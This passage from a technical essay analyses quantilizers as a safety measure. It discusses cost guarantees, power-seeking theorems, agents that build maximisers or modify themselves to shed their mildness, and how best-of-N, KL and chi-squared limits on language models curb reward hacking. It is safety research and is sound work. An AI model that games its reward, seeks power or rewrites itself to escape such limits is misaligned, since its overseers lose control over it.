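In the last row, the guarantee allows the catastrophe to happen every time. To choose a one-in-a-billion plan with certainty, the agent needs about 30 bits of optimisation, which means a cost multiplier of a billion. Even if the expected hidden cost under D were one cent, the limit on the agent's expected cost would be ten million dollars.

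The agent might do far less harm than the guarantee allows, but designers who rely on this need evidence about which actions are costly, which the guarantee doesn't provide. So on a task far outside what D does, the agent almost never succeeds if q is moderate, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing if q is very small.

Whether a quantilizer can be both effective and safe depends on how much rarer catastrophes are than successes under D. For an even chance of success and at most a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, catastrophes must be at least 50 times rarer than successes. This ratio is hard to establish for a task that nobody has accomplished, because the records contain no successes to compare with.

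One reply is to use quantilizers only where a modest improvement on human performance is enough. A firm might be happy with an agent that reliably trades as well as its people do on their best day in a hundred, which takes 6.6 bits of optimisation. Many useful tasks need only this kind of improvement, though tasks that people can't do at all need more.

Designers could also improve D, for instance by basing it on what people would do with more time or better advice. If this raised the chance of success from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the new base distribution would supply about 20 of the 30 bits, leaving about 10 for the quantilizer. The cost multiplier would then be 1,000, but it would apply to the expected cost of the new distribution, and the designers would have to establish again that this distribution is safe.

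Splitting the task into steps doesn't avoid the dilemma by itself, because the steps' multipliers are multiplied together. If a plan has three independent steps and a person would get each right once in a thousand tries, the agent still needs 30 bits of optimisation in total. Splitting can help if someone can check and correct each step before the next one starts.

Taylor asked in 2015 whether a conservative agent could be decisive in a much larger task, such as helping an organisation with superintelligent AI greatly reduce existential risk, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects. To judge this, Taylor wanted to know what capabilities the task would take. The number of bits of optimisation needed depends on how close capable people already are to succeeding. If a good team had a one in a hundred chance, 6.6 bits could be enough. If its chance were one in a billion, an agent that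 succeeded reliably would have no useful guarantee left.

### Quantilizing as a limit on output

In November 2021, the LessWrong user itaibn0 used the same count of bits to argue that quantilizers are a failure. The user claimed that, whatever the goal, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect optimiser whose strategy must fit in n bits. "About" means that one may need a few extra bits to match the other, but that number does not grow with n.

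The argument assumes that D is a distribution over all possible strategies, that D favours strategies with short descriptions, and that a description can be a computer program that produces the strategy. It then has to show that each agent can match the other.

To see that the quantilizer can match the optimiser, let a* be the best strategy that can be described in at most n bits. Under a suitable D, a* has a base probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ for some constant c. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ then never takes a strategy that scores below a*, because a* and the strategies that score higher fill the top fraction q.

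The optimiser can match the quantilizer by choosing from a numbered list of strategies that a pseudo-random number generator draws from D. On average, one entry in 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so a list of 8 × 2ⁿ entries contains at least one of these with a probability above 99.9 per cent. Writing down an entry's number takes only n + 3 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the generator and for the instruction to carry out the chosen entry. The first entry from the top fraction is the strategy a quantilizer would have drawn, so the optimiser can name that one or a better one.

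According to itaibn0, MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and found this unsatisfactory. If quantilizing amounts to the same restriction, it should be judged unsatisfactory too.

The performance argument holds for the kind of D it assumes, but designers would have little reason to trust that distribution. A random program could do anything, so its expected hidden cost may be enormous. A bound of 1/q times an enormous cost gives no reassurance, and itaibn0's criticism is fair on this point.

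A human base distribution is different because an action can have a short description and still be something people almost never do. Suppose ten bits are enough to specify a scheme that crashes the market and has the highest proxy utility. An optimiser limited to ten bits takes it every time. If a human trader would try it with probability one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 takes it with probability about one in a million. With this D, the optimiser therefore scores higher than the quantilizer.

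*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The designers have to trust the heap as a whole, but not each apple in it. Limiting the output doesn't protect them in this way, because a short message can still point to the rotten apple.

Equal performance therefore doesn't imply equal danger. The quantilizer's cost bound comes from drawing candidates from D, and an optimiser that had to do the same could have a similar bound. If it could choose only from N actions freshly drawn from D, it would take any given action a with probability at most N × D(a), however long its output was.

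### Whether quantilizers seek power

An agent with almost any goal may benefit from staying switched on and keeping its options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency to do so isn't limited to maximisers. They begin with an example from the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can die at once or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. Two of the three outcomes require survival, so a maximiser survives in two thirds of the possible ways to rearrange the outcomes' utilities.

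Their theorem for quantilizers generalises this count. Suppose a set B of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller set A, which means roughly that swapping A with any of n parts of B would leave the overall set of options unchanged. For any utility function, consider all the ways to rearrange its values among the outcomes. The rearrangements that make the quantilizer more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to one. This holds for every q, but only if the base distribution is uniform, giving every option the same probability.

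The proof uses a more general result about rules that depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Under such a rule, swapping the utilities of two options also swaps their chances of being chosen. A quantilizer with a uniform D has this property. If D gives one option a higher probability than another, swapping their utilities generally doesn't swap their chances, and the proof no longer applies.

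The conclusion can also fail. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off or stay on in one of two ways, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table counts how many of the six possible orders make each result more likely.

| Base distribution | q | Orders that favour staying on | Orders that favour being switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third for each outcome | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
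| 0.90 for off, 0.05 for each way of staying on | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| The same | 0.15 | 2 | 4 |
| The same | 0.05 | 4 | 2 |

If D strongly favours being switched off, the 0.5-quantilizer also favours it, however the utilities are ordered. This protection weakens as q shrinks. At q = 0.05 the agent always takes the best outcome, so the count is again the same as for a maximiser.

The probability cap limits power-seeking more directly. If D assigns power-seeking options a total probability of p, the agent chooses one with probability at most p/q, whatever its utility function. In the example, p is 0.1, so the 0.5-quantilizer stays on at most 20 per cent of the time. The theorem only counts utility functions and doesn't show how likely designers are to choose any of them.

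A uniform distribution over outcomes also favours power before any optimisation. At q = 1 the quantilizer ignores its utility function, but in the uniform example it still stays on two-thirds of the time. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Driving to a random destination requires an agent that can reach any destination, and sampling from a D that describes ordinary human actions doesn't require this ability.

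Human behaviour includes some power-seeking. People accumulate money and resist losing their jobs, so a D that describes ambitious traders could give such behaviour a high probability. A critic in a forum discussion also pointed out that an agent can come into conflict with people without taking its goal to an extreme. If it wants to make a few trillion paperclips and expects people to stop it, it may try to get rid of them. A modest goal therefore doesn't make an agent safe, though a quantilizer is unlikely to follow such a plan if the plan is sufficiently rare under D.

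### Building or becoming a maximiser

A mild agent might also choose to stop being mild. Stuart Armstrong raised this problem for satisficers in October 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. In his example, an agent values each paperclip equally and is content with an expected utility of 9, which it reaches once it is 90 per cent sure it has built ten paperclips. A maximiser with the same utility function would reach that level if any agent could, so the satisficer's rule allows it to become one and gives it no reason not to.

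Commenters pointed out that a separate maximiser, built to gather resources, might carry on after the satisficer had reached its target. Under another definition, a satisficer does not turn into a maximiser, but only because it is one from the start, with a utility that stops rising at some level.

A quantilizer is protected against this, as MIRI argued, because people rarely install maximisers. But the probability cap applies to each decision separately, and the agent has to install a maximiser only once. Suppose a human trader would do so once in 10,000 decisions. If a 0.01-quantilizer faces the same choice every day, the probability that it installs one within 100 days can reach 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the human. The protection is also weaker if traders routinely hand their work to automated optimisers, because D then gives delegation a high probability and even a quantilizer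 with a large q may delegate.

A quantilizer could also become less mild gradually. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer designs a successor that keeps the same proxy utility and the same q but uses the first agent's behaviour as its base distribution. The top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, so the successor is a 0.01-quantilizer relative to the original D. After nine generations, the effective q is one in a billion. To keep the total multiplier at 100 over ten generations, each agent would need a q of about 0.63.

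Abram Demski wrote about *recursive quantilization* in LessWrong posts of July 2018 and December 2020. The subject belongs to the study of *embedded agents*, which are part of the world they act on and can therefore change themselves. *Mild Optimization*, a LessWrong index page, also lists a 2022 post by Megan Kinniment on mild behaviour in such agents.

### Reflective stability

A decision rule is *reflectively stable* if an agent that follows it wouldn't choose to replace it. Some well-known rules fail this test, including causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by the effects it would cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an agent that learns someone is about to copy it, after which its payoff will depend on what both copies do. The agent would choose to replace causal decision theory before the copying, because the change will affect both copies,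 but not afterwards, when neither copy can causally affect the other.

There seems to be no published proof that quantilizers are reflectively stable. Whether an agent would keep quantilizing depends on how it would evaluate a new rule. If it used the guaranteed value G, with the same D, U and cost budget, it would have no reason to replace the best quantilizer, because no other strategy has a higher G.

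But an ordinary quantilizer ranks actions by proxy utility, which favours almost any less cautious rule. If it can rewrite itself and predicts the results correctly, it will rank becoming a maximiser near the top. Its designers may have used G to choose q, but G plays no part in the agent's ranking, so it gives the agent no reason to keep q at that value.

The agent might instead ignore how a rewrite would change its later choices. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls such agents ignorant and shows that they may or may not modify themselves, because a modification makes no difference to the value they calculate. An ignorant quantilizer would have no incentive either to become a maximiser or to remain a quantilizer.

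Tolerating small losses can also allow a rule to deteriorate. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) studies agents whose choices are initially within ε of the best expected discounted utility. If future utility is discounted by a factor γ at each step, self-modification can reduce the agent's expected utility from step t onwards by at most

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

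The actual loss can come within a factor of γ of this bound. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound rises from 0.01 at the first step to its maximum of 10 by step 67. If each step is worth at most 1, the agent could then lose everything it still had to gain. This happens because discounting shrinks a large future loss enough to fit within the agent's tolerance today. The result shows that an agent content with nearly the best choice may not preserve its own standards, although it isn't about quantilizers.

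An agent could also lose its mildness by reasoning about it. In an exchange in the newsletter of Forethought, a research nonprofit, one participant mentions the worry that AI systems made averse to risk "might reason their way out of risk aversion". Unlike the risk aversion discussed there, in which each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last, a quantilizer's preference for randomising is incompatible with maximising expected utility. An agent that came to accept the independence axiom would therefore have a reason to give up that preference. According to the same exchange, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem, which makes it hard to test whether a trained one would stay mild.

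Designers could rule out direct self-modification by removing it from D, which would hardly change the rest of the distribution because people rarely take that action. They could also run the sampling program on a separate computer that the agent has no ordinary way to alter. Indirect routes are harder to exclude. The agent might hire a programmer or publish a design that someone else later builds, and both are common human actions whose danger depends on the details.

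## Other ways of staying close to the base distribution

Developers of language models face much the same problem as designers of quantilizers. A trained model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, so it is a natural base distribution D. Developers then train a *reward model* on people's comparisons of answers and use its score as the proxy utility U. The true utility V is how good an answer really is. The reward model is fairly reliable on typical answers, but optimising too hard for its score leads to *reward hacking*, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Developers therefore limit how far the optimised model can move from D, though usually not with a probability cap.

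### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest method draws N answers from D and returns the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it is among the N draws, so

S(a) ≤ (probability that a is among the N draws) ≤ N × D(a).

Best-of-N sampling therefore meets the conservative cost constraint with q = 1/N. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent picks among the N draws, so the same cap holds for "soft" best-of-N, which picks by softmax. It also holds for the method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which estimates the reward model's uncertainty about each answer, subtracts a multiple of it from the answer's score, and picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. Developers can thus use what they know about where the reward model is unreliable without loosening the cap.

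By the optimality theorem, best-of-N can't have a higher expected proxy utility than the 1/N-quantilizer, and it usually has a lower one. Suppose the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 under D. With N = 10, the expected score is 10/11 (about 0.909) for best-of-N and 0.95 for the 0.1-quantilizer. Best-of-N makes an answer with score u N × uᴺ⁻¹ times as likely as it is under D, a factor that reaches 10 only when u = 1. The quantilizer makes every answer in the top tenth ten times as likely. Best-of-N needs 19 draws to reach an expected score of 0.95, and it can then make an answer up to 19 times as likely.

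In the trading example, best-of-5 chooses the harmful plan a₅ 4.9 per cent of the time, almost as often as the 0.2-quantilizer does. But it also chooses the mediocre a₂ 30 per cent of the time, when none of its five draws is better. Its expected proxy utility is 22.1 and its expected true utility is 12.3, compared with 26 and 16 for the quantilizer.

Quantilizers and best-of-N need about the same amount of sampling, since a quantilizer makes 1/q draws on average. But a quantilizer also needs a threshold, which developers would have to estimate for each prompt. Best-of-N doesn't need a threshold, which probably helps explain its popularity.

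If a developer selects piece by piece, the factors multiply, as they do with repeated quantilizing. Choosing the best of four candidates for each of 20 sentences makes the cap for the whole answer 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

### Limits on the average log ratio

When developers train a model on the reward instead of selecting among its answers, they usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence,

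Σ S(a) × ln[S(a)/D(a)].

The strategy that maximises expected reward minus this penalty is softmax sampling. The penalty depends on the average log ratio, whereas the probability cap limits the largest one. Suppose an agent raises one action from a probability of one in a million to one in ten and scales down all the others in proportion. Its KL divergence from D is

0.1 × ln(100,000) + 0.9 × ln(0.9) ≈ 1.06 nats,

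a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the hidden cost lies on that action, its expected value is now 100,000 times as high as under D. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence multiplies any expected cost by at most 2.9, because it has the same log ratio, ln(1/q), on every action it takes (apart from any at the threshold).

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when proxy scores have a heavy tail, policies can reach arbitrarily high average scores however small a KL divergence the developers allow. A heavy tail means that very high scores are rare but not exponentially rare. For example, suppose that under D the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1, so the average score is 1.5. Answers that score above a million have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If an agent raises this probability to one in 10,000, its average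 score rises to about 151.5, but its KL divergence from D is only 0.003 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence would have an average score of 1.502. If the high scores come from errors in the reward model, the true utility of a policy that favours them may be no higher than D's.

To see whether real reward models behave like this, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that the larger model overrates. If a policy produced the best of these 1 per cent of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35 nats and its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. The search didn't cover all possible inputs, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of current training.

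One of their results applies directly to quantilizers, although they describe the agent in it as a satisficer. The agent draws from D until it gets a score above t, which makes it a quantilizer whose q is the share of D above t. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility does, expected true utility falls back to D's average as t rises. If the error has a light enough tail and true utility has no upper limit, expected true utility grows without limit.

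A quantilizer with a very small q can lose everything it gained over imitation, and the probability cap doesn't prevent this. But if the errors are independent, it doesn't end up worse than imitation, which agrees with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis.

The independence matters even when errors have light tails. In another example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, true utility follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for answers whose true utility is outside the range from −1 to 1, but has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for answers inside it. Nearly all very high scores then belong to answers inside the range with large errors, so expected true utility stays below 1 however strict the selection is.

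### Chi-squared limits

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the chi-squared divergence, χ², to visits. For a single choice, it is the average of S(a)/D(a) under S, minus 1. Each time this ratio doubles, a chi-squared penalty roughly doubles, while a KL penalty grows by a fixed amount. In the example with the one-in-a-million action, χ² is about 10,000, which most developers would notice more readily than a KL divergence of 1.06 nats.

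A chi-squared limit also gives a bound on hidden cost. The expected cost under S is the average under D of the ratio times the cost. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ D(a) × [S(a)/D(a)] × c(a) ≤ √(Σ D(a)[S(a)/D(a)]²) × √(Σ D(a)c(a)²).

The sum under the first root is 1 + χ², so

expected hidden cost ≤ √[(1 + χ²) × (average squared cost under D)].

To use this bound, designers have to know the average squared cost, which depends much more on rare disasters than k does. The one-in-a-million action with a hidden cost of one million adds only 1 to k but adds a million to the average squared cost.

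In the trading example, the average hidden cost is 2 and the average squared cost is 400. If the designers know only the average squared cost, the best guaranteed value of any strategy is about −7, so the agent shouldn't act. But if they knew that the average squared cost was only 4, no plan could be very harmful. The hidden cost of a₅ could be at most 20, so always taking a₅ would guarantee a value of 80. The chi-squared bound is therefore useful when errors are spread fairly evenly across actions, and the quantilizer's bound is useful when they may be concentrated in a few rare ones.

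A KL limit requires still more knowledge, namely the same bound on the exponential average of the cost that softmax requires. The three limits therefore require different assumptions about D, and the probability cap requires the weakest.

The best strategy under a chi-squared limit lies between softmax and a quantilizer. It gives no probability to answers that score below some level λ, and above λ the ratio S(a)/D(a) rises linearly with the score. The table compares the rules for scores that are uniform between 0 and 1. The largest ratio is fixed at 10 in the first column of results, and the KL divergence is fixed at 1.40 nats, the value for best-of-10, in the second.

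| Rule | Expected score, largest ratio 10 | Expected score, KL divergence 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| Best-of-N | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Best rule under a chi-squared limit | 0.933 | 0.901 |
| Quantilizer | 0.950 | 0.877 |

The order reverses. Quantilizers therefore look inefficient when reward is plotted against KL divergence, as it is in much of this literature. This measure doesn't count avoiding very large ratios as an advantage.

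### Tests of the two penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties for training a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for true utility. The original model had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. With the best penalty weights, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. Using a penalty clearly helped. The experiment doesn't show which penalty is better, because the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

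Results in their other environments were also mixed. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and cars trained without a penalty blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that traffic already on the road could go faster. The best chi-squared penalty did slightly better there than the best KL penalty, but the best KL penalty did better in a simulated pandemic. Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilizers as an alternative but don't test them.

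The following year, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much true reward best-of-N can lose. They compare it with any other strategy S* that a developer might have hoped for. Let R be the highest possible reward, ε the root-mean-square error of the reward model under D, and C the average of S*(a)/D(a) under S*. Up to constants, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most

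R × C × ln(R/ε)/N + √N × ε.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a good answer, and the second grows because the reward model's errors matter more. The second term follows from the probability cap. If no answer is more than N times as likely as it is under D, then 1 + χ² is at most N, and the chi-squared bound gives √N × ε.

With the best choice of N, the shortfall is at most proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general. If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms. But if S* satisfies a probability cap, as a quantilizer does, the shortfall is at most proportional to ε, apart from a logarithm, and N only needs to be somewhat larger than the cap.

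They also propose a method that achieves the better rate in general. It uses rejection sampling to draw from the best distribution under a chi-squared penalty,

S(a) = D(a) × max[U(a) − λ, 0]/β,

where β is the weight of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Drawing more samples only brings the result closer to this distribution, so the developer can increase N without making the selection more extreme. With rewards between 0 and R, no answer becomes more than R/β + 1 times as likely as under D. For softmax with the same β, the factor can be as large as exp(R/β). If R/β is 20, these limits are 21 and about 485 million. The method thus enforces a probability cap as a by-product, and the cap keeps the number of samples manageable.

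Huang and colleagues tested it on school mathematics problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

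The chi-squared method helps most with the weakest reward model. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192. Many of the differences across the full set of tasks weren't statistically significant. They suspect this is because every answer was either right or wrong. The ideal strategy is then to draw from D until a correct answer comes up, which makes all correct answers more likely by the same factor. A quantilizer that could rank answers by true utility would do the same, and this is the case in which best-of-N is close to optimal.

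### Where true reward peaks

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues studied how a developer can find the point at which more selection starts to do harm in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). In one experiment, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy match the true reward except at the top of the ranking, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this mismatch affected only the top 5 per cent of answers, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen temperature earned about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

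They then used 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. An established reward model supplied the true scores, and the proxies were much smaller models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs true reward rose and then fell as N grew, and stopping at the peak avoided the decline. When a proxy conflicted with the true scores throughout, it was best not to select at all.

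HedgeTune, their method for finding the peak, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, whatever the true reward is, but this theorem has counterexamples. If an answer better than a fraction u of D by proxy score has a true reward of u − 1.4u¹⁰ + 3u¹⁰⁰, best-of-N earns about 0.52 at N = 4, falls to 0.48 at N = 11 and rises to 0.81 at N = 50. The conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking, as it did in the experiment with 60,000 answers. Otherwise, a developer who stops at the first peak may miss a higher reward at larger N, and no test on small N would reveal it.

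### When D is an imitation

All these limits are relative to D, which may be a model that only approximates the people the developers trust. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a KL limit can then fail even if the imitation is very good, again because the model may give a small probability to an action the person never takes. An agent that copies the model exactly then has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite one from the person.

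The main theorem concerns situations that the imitator has never met. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis about the person, and more to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event happens, and from then on predicts that the person will maximise the proxy utility. This second hypothesis has a program Δ bits longer, where Δ is small if the event and the proxy are simple to describe. Both hypotheses fit the past data equally well, because the event has not yet happened. So after the event the imitator gives the proxy-maximising policy a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), even if the person would never follow it.

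The argument is also relevant to quantilizers, because it gives a lower limit on the probability of a whole policy. Suppose Δ is 20, so the proxy-maximising policy has a probability of about one in a million under D. A quantilizer that ranks whole policies and uses a q of one in a million would then certainly choose a policy that scores at least as well on the proxy as that one.

With a larger q, the quantilizer is much safer than an agent with the corresponding KL limit. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer follows the proxy-maximising policy at most about one time in 10,000. The corresponding KL limit, about 6.6 bits, allows an agent to follow it 38 per cent of the time.

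More training data doesn't solve the problem, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also trained a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, a strong open model at the time, and report that it exploited the fact that Mixtral does not assign very low probability to simple behaviour. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but testing this would take too much computation for now.

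### What the experiments imply for quantilizers

None of the language-model experiments described here used a quantilizer, but the best-of-N results are still relevant to quantilizers because best-of-N amounts to quantilizing with a random q.

Best-of-N works like a quantilizer whose threshold is the second-highest score among the N draws, because, given that score, the winning answer is a random draw from the part of D that scores higher. The corresponding q varies from one set of draws to the next and averages 2/(N + 1), or about 0.18 for N = 10.

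The expected true reward of best-of-N is therefore an average of the expected true rewards of quantilizers with different values of q. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so whatever the true reward is, some quantilizer does at least as well as best-of-N. Since the distribution of q depends only on N, a single q also does at least as well on average over many prompts. Softmax and the chi-squared method are mixtures of quantilizers too, because the higher an answer scores, the more likely both make it relative to the base distribution. But their mixtures differ between prompts, so the best q may too.

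The best quantilizer could thus have gained at least as much on the same prompts as Huang and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues found for best-of-N. Their results are useful evidence that moderate selection from a language model can beat both imitation and extreme selection, which Carey's small experiments had shown clearly in only one task. But developers can't use this argument to work out which q is best. The best q could even be smaller than 1/N, which would break the cap that best-of-N satisfies. For N = 10, the random q is below 0.1 about a quarter of the time.

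The experiments provide less evidence about the quantilizer's guarantee. In most of them, true utility was another reward model's score or the correctness of an answer, and the researchers measured the average result, not the worst result that a given cost budget k allows. Researchers could test the guarantee more directly without generating any new text, because Khalaf and colleagues already have proxy and true scores for 12,600 answers to each of hundreds of prompts. One could then put both scores on a common scale, estimate k, choose q by its guaranteed value, and compare the top fraction q of answers with the best of N.

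Even then, such a sample would probably miss the rare catastrophic answers that are the main reason for a probability cap.
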